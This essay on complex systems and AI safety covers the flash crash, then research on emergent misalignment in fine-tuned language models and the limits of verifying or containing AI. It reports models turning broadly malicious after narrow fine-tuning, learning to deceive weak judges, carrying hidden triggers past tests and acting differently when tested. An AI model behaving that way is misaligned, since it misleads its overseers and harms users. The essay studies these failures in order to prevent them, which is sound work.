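The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that driving in American urban areas grows roughly in proportion to the length of their motorways. This is good evidence that new roads fill with traffic, but not that they usually make journeys slower.

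### Emergence, redundancy and goals that nobody chose

The argument relies on emergence as well as feedback loops. Emergence means that a system's large-scale behaviour is hard to reduce to the behaviour of its parts. In a traffic jam, for example, every car may be working perfectly, so there is no faulty part to replace. Such systems also organise themselves. The 4,000 commuters on a road got there without anyone assigning them to it, so there is no one in charge who can simply reassign them.

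Complex systems often have several parts that do the same job. If a city closes one street, drivers use the next one. Engineers build this redundancy into machines so that they keep running when a part fails. The same redundancy is an obstacle for a regulator, because the system also keeps running when the regulator blocks a part.

The argument's proponent adds that complex adaptive systems tend to acquire goals that nobody gave them. A company may exist to make useful products, while its managers launch products to win promotion and then abandon them. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, each infected person infected about one other person on average. People became more careful when cases rose and less careful when cases fell, which made cases rise again. A policy that reduced infections therefore achieved less than its designers expected, as if society were defending a target.

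The word "goal" is useful because one short description lets us predict how the system will react to many different policies. But nobody wanted that rate of infection, and nothing in society represented it as a target. The proponent expects self-preservation and growth to be the most common emergent goals. This is plausible for organisations, because those that don't try to survive tend to disappear, but it is less clear what would select for such goals inside a neural network.

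One critic called the thesis partly circular. People often call a system complex because they find it hard to understand, and a system that is hard to understand will be hard to control. This is a fair complaint about loose uses of "complex". If the word means having many parts that adapt to one another, the thesis is not circular, but it has exceptions. For example, traffic lights control thousands of drivers, who respond to a red light by stopping.

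The same critic objected that the examples describe single attempts, whereas people who try repeatedly learn from the results. The road model supports this. Once journey times reach 42 minutes, the city has learned that a faster road draws passengers off the train. Suppose another city uses this knowledge, leaves its road alone and pays for a train that always takes 36 minutes. The switching that defeated the first plan will make this one work, because drivers will move to the train until driving also takes 36 minutes, which happens when 3,200 people drive.

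A system may adapt to repeated attempts to control it. For example, a low dose of antibiotics kills the weakest bacteria and leaves the more resistant ones to multiply. The proponent fears a similar result if developers train an AI with error-prone human judges and gradually improve them, because the AI could learn to deceive the weak judges and get better at deception as the judges improve. The proponent recommends using good judges from the start, though one reader doubted that any could exist once an AI is more capable than the people overseeing it. Researchers could still train adversaries that beat the Go program KataGo after nine rounds of repairs, which is a reason not to rely on repetition alone.

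### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered much of the loss within minutes. The staffs of two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), gives a central role to a single selling program with a very simple rule.

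An investment firm wanted to protect itself against a fall in the value of its shares, so it decided to sell 75,000 E-Minis. An E-Mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies, at $50 per index point. With the index near 1,100, the order was worth about $4.1 billion. The program's rule was

rate of selling = 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute,

and it took no account of price or time. A rule like this is reasonable if heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers. On that afternoon it did not mean that:

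1. The program started at 2:32 p.m. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts.
2. These traders avoid holding large positions for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold contracts on, which added to the pressure on the price.
3. Trading volume rose as the same contracts passed back and forth, and the program sold faster because its rule depended on volume.
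4. Other buyers withdrew. The buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.
5. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute. The program then aims to sell 1,800 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 60,000 a minute, the program aims to sell 5,400, although no new buyer has arrived.

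At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety system stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds, because further sales threatened to push the price down in a cascade. The regulators reported that pressure to sell eased during the pause and interest in buying grew (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME, said that trading resumed at 1,056.75 and reached 1,097 within three minutes, a rise of 3.8%.

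Preliminary figures that the SEC (2010) presented later that month show the whole afternoon:

| Time | E-Mini price compared with the previous day's close |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | −1.78% |
| 2:40 | −4.43% |
| Lowest point, 2:45 to 2:47 | −9.18% |
| 3:00 | −5.12% |
| 4:00 | −3.48% |

The fall from 2:40 to the lowest point was about 5%, consistent with the joint report's figure of more than 5% between 2:41 and the pause. The table also shows that prices were already falling before the program started.

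The trouble spread to individual shares, where many traders' systems had shut down automatically. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from the shares' value moments earlier, some at a penny or less and others at as much as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. It followed the same rule during the fall and the recovery, so the rule alone cannot explain the fall. Its effect depended on what the other traders were doing. The timing suggests that the pause helped by breaking the loop between them, but nobody can rerun the afternoon without the pause to see whether buyers would have returned anyway.

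### The dispute over the cause

An early theory was that somebody had mistakenly typed too large an order for Procter & Gamble shares, a "fat finger" error. The regulators' preliminary review found no evidence of a typing error or hacking but could not completely rule out either (CU Times, 2010). According to Encyclopedia.pub, investigators discredited the theory by establishing that Procter & Gamble's shares fell after the E-Mini had dropped sharply.

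CME objected to the joint report's emphasis on one seller, arguing that the seller's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million E-Minis traded that day and that the selling was a legitimate way to reduce risk. The day's total is a poor comparison, though, because the effect of the selling depended on how many buyers there were while prices fell. By the report's count, the program sold about 35,000 contracts during the fall. Over the same period, among investors building or reducing lasting positions, sellers sold a net 80,000 contracts and buyers bought 50,000. The program's sales were larger than that gap of 30,000.

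A better comparison is with another sale of at least this size that the firm had made in the previous twelve months. People and programs handled that sale together, taking account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The market was calmer then, so the speed of selling may not account for the whole difference.

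People also disagree about how high-frequency traders affected the market that day. Encyclopedia.pub reports that one inquiry found automated trading had made it more stable. The joint report describes firms that first absorbed the selling and then added to it, so the answer may depend on which minutes an investigator examines.

According to press accounts of the joint report, market manipulation had not caused the plunge. In 2015, however, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large E-Mini orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the plunge. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The authorities said his orders had contributed to the imbalance in the market. The orders could have contributed without being the main cause, since the public was also nervous, one seller was selling fast, and traders were reacting to one another within milliseconds.

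Regulators can learn from repeated attempts, as the changes after the flash crash show. In 2010 a halt to the whole stock market required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The index fell at most 9.16% in the crash, according to the SEC, so the halt was not triggered. The first coordinated halt now comes at 7%, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. It depends on the S&P 500, which fell 8.58% in the flash crash, enough to trigger it. CME also kept short automatic pauses. Several of them interrupted trading in share-index futures on 9 April 2025, after the US government announced a pause in tariffs, according to Interactive Brokers.

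Even trading halts can change how investors behave. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they closed its markets early on two days. The regulator said the halts had acted like a magnet, because investors who feared being unable to sell rushed to sell as prices approached the level that would trigger a halt.

### A narrow change with broad effects in language models

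Neural networks differ from markets in that traders pursue their own interests, while a network's parts only do arithmetic, and its weights normally stay fixed after training. The proponent of the complex-systems argument admits this difference but replies that groups of neurons might come to act like agents, as compulsions seem to in the human brain, which is speculative. A more convincing reply is that a network and its users together form an adaptive system, since some users look for a way around each safeguard a developer adds.

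Developers also intervene in the network itself by training it further, and this can change much more than they intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, by training it further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

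Another AI model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the original rates as 20% on 8 selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had registered in advance. The 6% rate is a fairer guide to how broad the change was, although the 20% rate is better known.

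The researchers also trained models on practically the same flawed code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so it seems that the earlier models had learned something from what the code implied about its author's intentions.

OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the corresponding sets of correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

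Wang and colleagues also found the effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers. Some of the resulting models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. A numerical reward carries far less information than examples to copy, so it could hardly have taught the model a whole malicious character. The team suspects that the model already had this character and that training made it more active.

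To test this, the researchers looked for directions in the model's internal activity that grew stronger after the harmful training. Of about 2.1 million candidates, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one was normally active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

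Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four openly available models, raising misalignment in healthy models to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination. In Nadaf's experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model, blocking a group of such directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random group of the same size made no difference. But blocking the first group also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it is not yet a practical fix.

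This mechanism explains why training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. A model could fit the training examples by learning to write flawed code and leaving everything else unchanged, or by behaving in general like someone who means harm. The second change affects far more of its behaviour but may be easier to make, because the model already contains that character. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that found the general solution easier to reach. They tried different training schedules on one set of bad financial advice and found that no run learned the advice equally well while staying much better aligned elsewhere.

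People who intervene in a complex system expect to change one part, but they also change others that depend on it. This happens both in a market, where the reaction counteracts the intervention, and in the language model, whose behaviour changes in the intended direction but much too far.

### How common it is, and whether developers can undo it

Emergent misalignment does not always occur. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared late in training, when the model had nearly finished learning the task, so stopping early often prevented it. In similar tests with medical data, stopping early prevented it in 67% of cases. But Zhang and colleagues usually saw misalignment increase steadily as the model fitted its training data better. Both findings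 could hold if the last small improvements on the task cause most of the misalignment.

The measurements are also fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. Its tests on 8 models and 13 sets of training data found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Even presenting flawed code as material for a security course, which serves as a control, does not always lower the rate. In Nadaf's smaller model, code presented this way produced misaligned answers at rates of 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the same code without that framing.

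The first results on reversing the damage were encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples in each, and misalignment fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice and at first saw an even faster recovery, with about 40 examples of safe advice seeming to repair it. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. The GPT-4o result came from another model and other data, so this doesn't refute it, but it shows how easily people can mistake the effect of a superficial feature of the training data for a change of character.

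A repair can also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies: mixing harmless examples into the training data, training on good behaviour afterwards, and "inoculation", in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the bad behaviour so that the model does not learn to behave that way in general. Each could produce a model that passed the standard tests but became broadly misaligned again when a prompt contained certain cues. The researchers found these cues hard to list in advance. A developer who repeatedly tested and repaired a model would therefore learn mainly about the prompts in the test, which limits the critic's point that repeated attempts provide information.

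### How well the proposed safeguards hold up

The proponent of the complex-systems argument suggests training AI systems to have limited aims, so that they stop pursuing a goal after a certain point. The flash crash shows that limits are useful but must apply to the right quantity. The selling program was limited to 75,000 contracts, but it had no limit on how far the price could fall. The hope is that an AI system trained to stop in many particular tasks will learn restraint in general. Emergent misalignment makes it more believable that narrow training can have broad effects, and GPT-4o's recovery after training on secure code suggests that good behaviour can spread too. However, neither experiment tested restraint, and a developer cannot assume that a model will learn the intended lesson.

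The evidence for avoiding positive feedback loops is better. In the road model, the loop between passengers and train services turned a useless investment into a harmful one, and the flash crash ended within seconds of a pause that interrupted the traders' reactions to one another. Such a loop can arise in AI development when one model produces training data for the next. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but a model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. Filtering out visibly bad data is therefore not enough to break the loop.

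The advice to grow large safe systems from small safe ones has mixed support. It implies that developers should make a model safe from the start of training rather than rely on later corrections. The work on personas supports this, since the harmful characters seem to come from the text models are first trained on. But a safe starting point did not prevent emergent misalignment when Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of bad advice. The ordinary model became about as misaligned as a version that had never had safety training. Safety training did help o3-mini under reinforcement learning, where the version without it became substantially more misaligned.

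Diversity is meant to keep AI systems from all failing in the same way and to let them check one another. The number-sequence experiment offers some support for this, because hidden traits passed between models only when both started from the same or a very similar base model. Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that 10 of 12 open models did not consistently become misaligned also suggests that models differ in their weaknesses. But Vetter and colleagues found similar harmful personas in all four models they studied, and models from different companies learn from much of the same web text. The proponent also concedes that a population of AI systems with different goals might behave worse as a whole, because competition would favour the systems best at gaining resources.

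## Can limits on a system be proved when its behaviour cannot be predicted?

Early stopping, limited aims and a diversity of models may make a bad outcome less likely, but none of them rules it out. A proof can rule it out by establishing a safety property, which is a statement that a system never reaches certain bad states, whatever path it takes. People can prove such a statement for some systems whose path nobody can predict.

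The logistic map, *x* → *rx*(1 − *x*), is one of these systems. Its proof starts by rewriting the product:

*x*(1 − *x*) = ¼ − (*x* − ½)².

A square is never negative, so the product is never more than ¼. It is also never below 0 while *x* is between 0 and 1. So if *r* is between 0 and 4, the next value lies between 0 and *r*/4, which is at most 1. The same argument applies to every later value. At *r* = 4 the map is chaotic, so nobody can forecast its path far ahead, but every value still lies between 0 and 1.

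The proof doesn't require *r* to stay the same. The controller that held this map at its fixed point kept *r* between 3.85 and 3.95. If a fault made the controller pick values at random from that range, the state would move away from the fixed point but could not leave the interval from 0 to 1.

### Invariants, barriers and Lyapunov functions

An invariant set is a set of states that a system cannot leave once it is inside. To prove a safety property, an engineer looks for a set that meets three conditions:

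1. It contains every possible starting state.
2. Every possible step from a state in the set leads to another state in the set.
3. It contains no bad state.

The engineer has to consider only one step from each state, so there is no path to follow and no prediction horizon.

Finding a suitable set can be hard. Suppose that *r* is 3.9, the path starts at 0.3, and any value below 0.05 is bad. The obvious set, all values from 0.05 to 1, fails the second condition because 0.99 leads to 0.039. The proof has to show that the path never reaches 0.99. No step leads to a value above *r*/4, which is 0.975, and 0.975 itself leads to 0.095. The smaller set from 0.095 to 0.975 meets all three conditions.

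Engineers often describe such a set with a barrier function, which gives each state a number. The number is zero or less at every starting state and positive at every bad one, and no step takes it from zero or less to a positive value. A Lyapunov function meets a stronger condition, because it keeps falling until the system reaches its target. If the weather and heating are steady, the office that loses a tenth of its temperature gap every hour also gets about a tenth closer to its settling temperature each hour. The square of the remaining distance is a Lyapunov function, since it falls to about 81% of its previous value each hour. This proves where the temperature will end up. It also provides invariant sets, since an office within two degrees of the settling temperature stays within two degrees.

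Similar proofs work for systems that seem impossible to predict without simulating every step. In Rule 110, a white cell takes the colour of its right-hand neighbour. If every cell to the right of some point starts white, each of those cells has a white right-hand neighbour and stays white, so the pattern can never spread past that point, however complicated it becomes on the left.

### Why no checker works for every program

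These proofs depended on someone finding the right set for one particular rule. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that nobody can build a general checker that takes any program and any safety property and always gives the right answer.

Alan Turing showed that no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite, running for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

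Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. "Non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) sets it out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, turns a checker for the property into a checker for stopping:

1. Suppose that a program that never answers lacks the property, and choose some program *q* that has it.
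2. To find out whether a program *M* stops on an input *w*, write a new program. Given any input, it first runs *M* on *w*, and then does whatever *q* would do with the input.
3. If *M* stops, the new program computes the same thing as *q*, so it has the property. If *M* never stops, the new program never answers, so it lacks the property.

Checking the new program for the property would therefore show whether *M* stops, and no checker can determine that in every case. If a program that never answers has the property, the same argument works with a *q* that lacks it.

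*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applied this construction to AI. The paper defines a superintelligent machine as one whose program can simulate any other program and takes the state of the world as its input, and it assumes that the machine has at least one operation that harms people. A program could then run any calculation and perform the harmful operation if the calculation finished, so deciding whether the program is harmful means deciding whether the calculation stops. The paper concludes that no procedure can contain every such machine, which would mean blocking it when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise.

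Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise conclude from theorems of this kind that a 100% guarantee of security is out of reach, but the logistic map shows that this is too strong a claim about individual systems. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works on any program, always answers and is always right, but a checker can still avoid wrong answers if it sometimes answers "don't know". For example, a checker could approve only programs in which every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions. Every program it approved would stop, but it would also reject many harmless programs that stop for other reasons.

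The "busy beaver" problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to show how hard containment would be, shows that people can sometimes settle particular cases without a general method. A busy beaver is the program that runs for the most steps before stopping, among all those of a given size in a very simple language. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, the record for programs with five internal states was 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 programs were believed to run for ever but had not been proved to. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases, using several kinds of argument for different programs, and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. Success with one size of program does not guarantee success with the next, and the collaboration has already found a six-state program for which the question of whether it stops depends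 on an unsolved problem in mathematics.

### A program built to be checked

The main reply to Alfonseca and colleagues is that engineers do not have to accept an arbitrary program. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But people can build an unlimited number of systems with a desired property by starting with components that provably have it and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

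Melo and colleagues also recommend building AI systems that always stop. An ordinary neural network always stops because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each answer. If its input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle check all 2^*L* inputs. With 80 bits, a computer that checked 10^18 inputs a second would need two weeks. A few pages of text contain many thousands of bits, which makes checking every possible input impractical. An agent that repeatedly calls a network might run for ever, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces it to finish after a set number of steps.

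A more practical suggestion in the same paper is to put a filter after the network. A separate function checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default, so nobody has to analyse the network. Suppose that a complicated AI system runs an office heater, which can add at most 3 degrees an hour, and that the room must never exceed 25°C. A switch reads the temperature every five minutes and turns the heater off if the reading is 24.7°C or more. The heater can add only 0.25 degrees between readings, so the room cannot pass 24.95°C, whatever the AI system does. The proof assumes that the thermometer and the switch work and that the heater is the only source of heat.

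The switch is easy to design because "too hot" is easy to define and the system can affect the temperature only through one device. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judging function is the main difficulty in practice. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a further problem for text filters, citing a proof that some language models can be built so that no efficient filter could tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

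Alfonseca and colleagues answer that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people want it to solve, such as epidemics and poverty. Formal verification works on restricted programs with restricted inputs, but these problems involve the whole world. This is a serious objection to proving that such a system never harms anyone, but a much weaker objection to proving a narrower limit, such as that the system cannot write to a particular database.

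Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of unproved programs and are, for all practical purposes, confident that these will not start a nuclear war, but they doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, replies that their argument does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes the use of Rice's theorem, arguing that it cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait. One reason for caution in applying the theorem is that it concerns only what a program computes, whereas harm also depends on what the computer is connected to, so a program that is harmless on a laptop may be dangerous in a power station.

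### Three recent claims of impossibility

Real computers have finite memory, so questions about their behaviour are decidable in principle. Recent arguments therefore also rely on how long it would take to compute an answer.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) treats an AI system as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and calls it safe if no input produces a harmful output. The paper shows that checking whether a system is safe in this sense is coNP-complete. One input that produces a harmful output proves a system unsafe, but no known method can prove every safe system safe in a reasonable time. The proof converts a logical formula into a system that does harm exactly when the formula is false. The system is then safe only if the formula is true for every combination of its variables' values, and each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. Yao assumes that the AI can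 represent any such formula and that the checker must handle all of them.

Yao's claim that the safe settings of a common type of neural network have measure zero is also wrong as stated. Measure zero means that a randomly chosen setting has no chance of being safe. A counterexample is a tiny network of this type that multiplies its input, a number between 0 and 1, by an adjustable weight, where outputs above 1 are harmful. Every weight up to 1 is safe, which is half of all possible weights. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random systems (0.372%) met the safety threshold, which also counts against the claim.

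Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare, and replies that a capable AI with the wrong aims would search for them. This is a good reply when the worst cases are inputs to a system. Researchers found positions that beat the Go program KataGo because they searched for them. The reply is less convincing when the worst cases are systems that are hard to check, because engineers can choose a design that makes checking easy. They lose some of that choice if an AI system writes the code. A cautious checker would still reject any code it could not prove safe, but it might then reject almost everything useful.

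Gumbau Mezquita proves that no checker can decide, for every self-rewriting system that is known to be safe now, whether it will be safe after its next modification. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "stays safe after the change". It assumes that the system can carry out any computation, that at least one safe version turns into an unsafe one, and that nothing else restricts how the system rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe at one moment, although this may take far too long.

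The theorem rules out a single method that covers every self-modifying system, but particular systems may still have proofs. It therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that people can certify lasting safety only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. The logistic map stays between 0 and 1 even if *r* changes at every step for ever. Similarly, the office heater's AI system could rewrite itself every night without affecting the proof about the switch, provided that it could not rewrite the switch. Gumbau Mezquita calls this approach shielding, and says the theorem does not apply when the permitted changes are suitably restricted. In the paper's view, these restrictions take away some of the system's capacity to improve itself.

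The paper also rejects supervision by other AI systems, including proposals such as debate. It argues that a supervisor weaker than the system it checks will have blind spots, and that one strong enough to have none would need its own supervisor. The heater switch is a counterexample to the first claim, because it measures only the temperature and that is enough for the one property it protects. The argument is stronger against a supervisor meant to judge everything a general-purpose system does.

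Großmann collects many results of this kind, but claims less for them than the paper's title suggests. He writes that they are worst-case results and that some narrow objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions. He says his argument is about general guarantees for open-ended use, where he considers worst-case analysis appropriate because such guarantees have to cover rare cases too. He also argues that very reliable systems may not be reliable enough when millions of people use them, or when one failure can spread to other systems.

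Großmann agrees with Melo and colleagues about most of the mathematics. They disagree about whether the systems people want would still be worth having if they were restricted enough to be checked, and no theorem about arbitrary programs can settle that.

### What finite testing can establish

Developers usually test systems instead of proving anything about them. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that, whatever goals developers give a language model, they can never know whether it has learned a misaligned interpretation of them until it misbehaves. He concludes that safety testing can at best create an illusion that the problem has gone away. As with the CoinRun agent, a finite set of test results fits more than one interpretation, always including one that leads the system to behave well except in conditions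 that nobody has tested.

In Gumbau Mezquita's mathematical example, the possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and in round *t* the developers test every input from 0 to *t*. A system could change between rounds so that in round *t* it handled inputs up to *t* correctly and all later inputs wrongly. It would pass every test in every round, yet always fail on the first untested input. Yao proves that even a fixed system can pass any finite set of tests and still have a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour outside that set.

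These arguments show that passing tests does not by itself prove that a system will behave well in all conditions, but they do not show that systems which pass and later misbehave are likely. Tests can also prove more when people know something about how the system works. If a function is known to be a straight line, two exact measurements determine it everywhere. If a program's answers depend only on ten yes-or-no inputs, 1,024 tests cover every case. Arvan is right about a language model treated as a black box that accepts any text, but "illusion" is too strong a word because tests can measure how often a system fails in ordinary use.

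Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*pn*).

This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so 3,000 trials without a failure are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Yao argues that society will demand a rate of 1 in a billion or less from the most powerful systems, which would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. A system that made 1,000 decisions a second could complete them in 35 days. But the result would apply only if the trials resembled real use. KataGo could have won millions of games against normal opponents without facing the ring attack, and a system that could recognise a test might behave differently in real use.

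### What people have verified

The best-known large proof about software concerns the kernel seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires. A computer checked every step. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years. Testing had already found 16 defects, and the attempt to prove the code correct exposed another 144.

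The proof covers every program that people might run on seL4, even though nobody can predict which programs they will run or what those programs will do. Later proofs showed that, in a suitable configuration, one program cannot alter another's data without permission. The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct, though researchers later removed the need to trust the compiler. The specification left out timing, so the proof could not rule out attacks that infer secrets from how long an operation takes. The Spectre attacks, made public in 2018, work this way on many ordinary processors.

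Neural networks are harder to verify because nobody writes their rules by hand. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete. They also verified several properties of networks of this type that were prototypes for a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 5 inputs and 300 internal units. Each unit can be on or off, which gives 2^300 combinations, but the researchers' program avoided examining most of them. For some properties, the program found a counterexample instead of a proof.

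Since then, researchers have compared their programs in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2024, and a program called α,β-CROWN won for the fourth year in a row. Recent problem sets have included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A typical problem is to determine whether the network would give the same answer if someone changed the pixels of one particular image by no more than a small amount. A proof that the answer would stay the same does not show that the answer is correct, and it does not apply to images that differ more from the original.

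Even these narrow proofs can fail if they ignore rounding. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic may certify a network as robust when it is not robust on a real computer. They constructed images that changed the network's answer even though the verifier had ruled this out.

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes how to benefit from a complex system without verifying it. The engineer builds a controller that performs well but is too complicated to check, along with a less capable one that is simple enough to verify. The engineer then uses a Lyapunov function to find a set of states from which the simple controller can always recover. The complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a monitor switches to the simple one before the state can leave that set.

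Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast sorting program may be too complicated to verify, but checking that a list is in order takes a single pass. If the fast program's list fails the check, or if the program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. He also cites the Boeing 777, which had both a sophisticated flight controller made for it and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

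The guarantee depends on a simple controller that can recover the physical system, a correct model of that system and a monitor that reacts in time. For an aircraft, engineers have equations they can use to calculate which states are recoverable. For an AI agent that works on files, restoring a backup can serve as the simple controller, but only for actions that a backup can undo.

### Guaranteed safe AI and what a proof leaves open

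In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general programme called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model of how actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI system satisfies the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of harm. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made a related proposal in 2023, and Melo and colleagues see their work as support for it.

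Writing in 2026, Großmann still treats this as a proposed route to safety. He objects that any guarantee would depend on the specification and the world model, and that it assumes a great deal to expect an accurate enough model of an open and changing world. Supporters do not dispute that the guarantee would depend on both. The methods used for the proofs about seL4 and the collision-avoidance networks already work, but those proofs concern exactly defined code or arithmetic. A model of how people would respond to a new drug or a persuasive message would have to rely on much less certain science.

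Simple arithmetic shows how much the model matters. Whatever the verifier proves,

chance of harm ≤ chance that the model is wrong + chance of harm if the model is right.

Suppose the verifier limits the last term to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance of a serious error in the world model. The proof then guarantees only that the chance of harm is at most slightly over 1%. A better verifier would hardly lower this bound. Developers would have to improve the model or choose a property that depends on less of the world. A proof about the office switch depends on little more than a thermometer and a heater, while a proof that an AI system will never make anyone worse off would depend on almost everything in the world.

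A small error in a model can make a proved limit fail. If an engineer measures *r* in the logistic map as 4 when it is really 4.01, a value near 0.5 leads to one slightly above 1. The next value is negative, and later values fall towards minus infinity. From a typical start, this happens within a few dozen steps. The engineer could have allowed for the error by requiring the measured *r* to be at most 3.9, leaving a margin of 0.1. People can often estimate how large a margin a physical quantity needs, but it is much less clear what the margin would be for a specification that left out something people care about.
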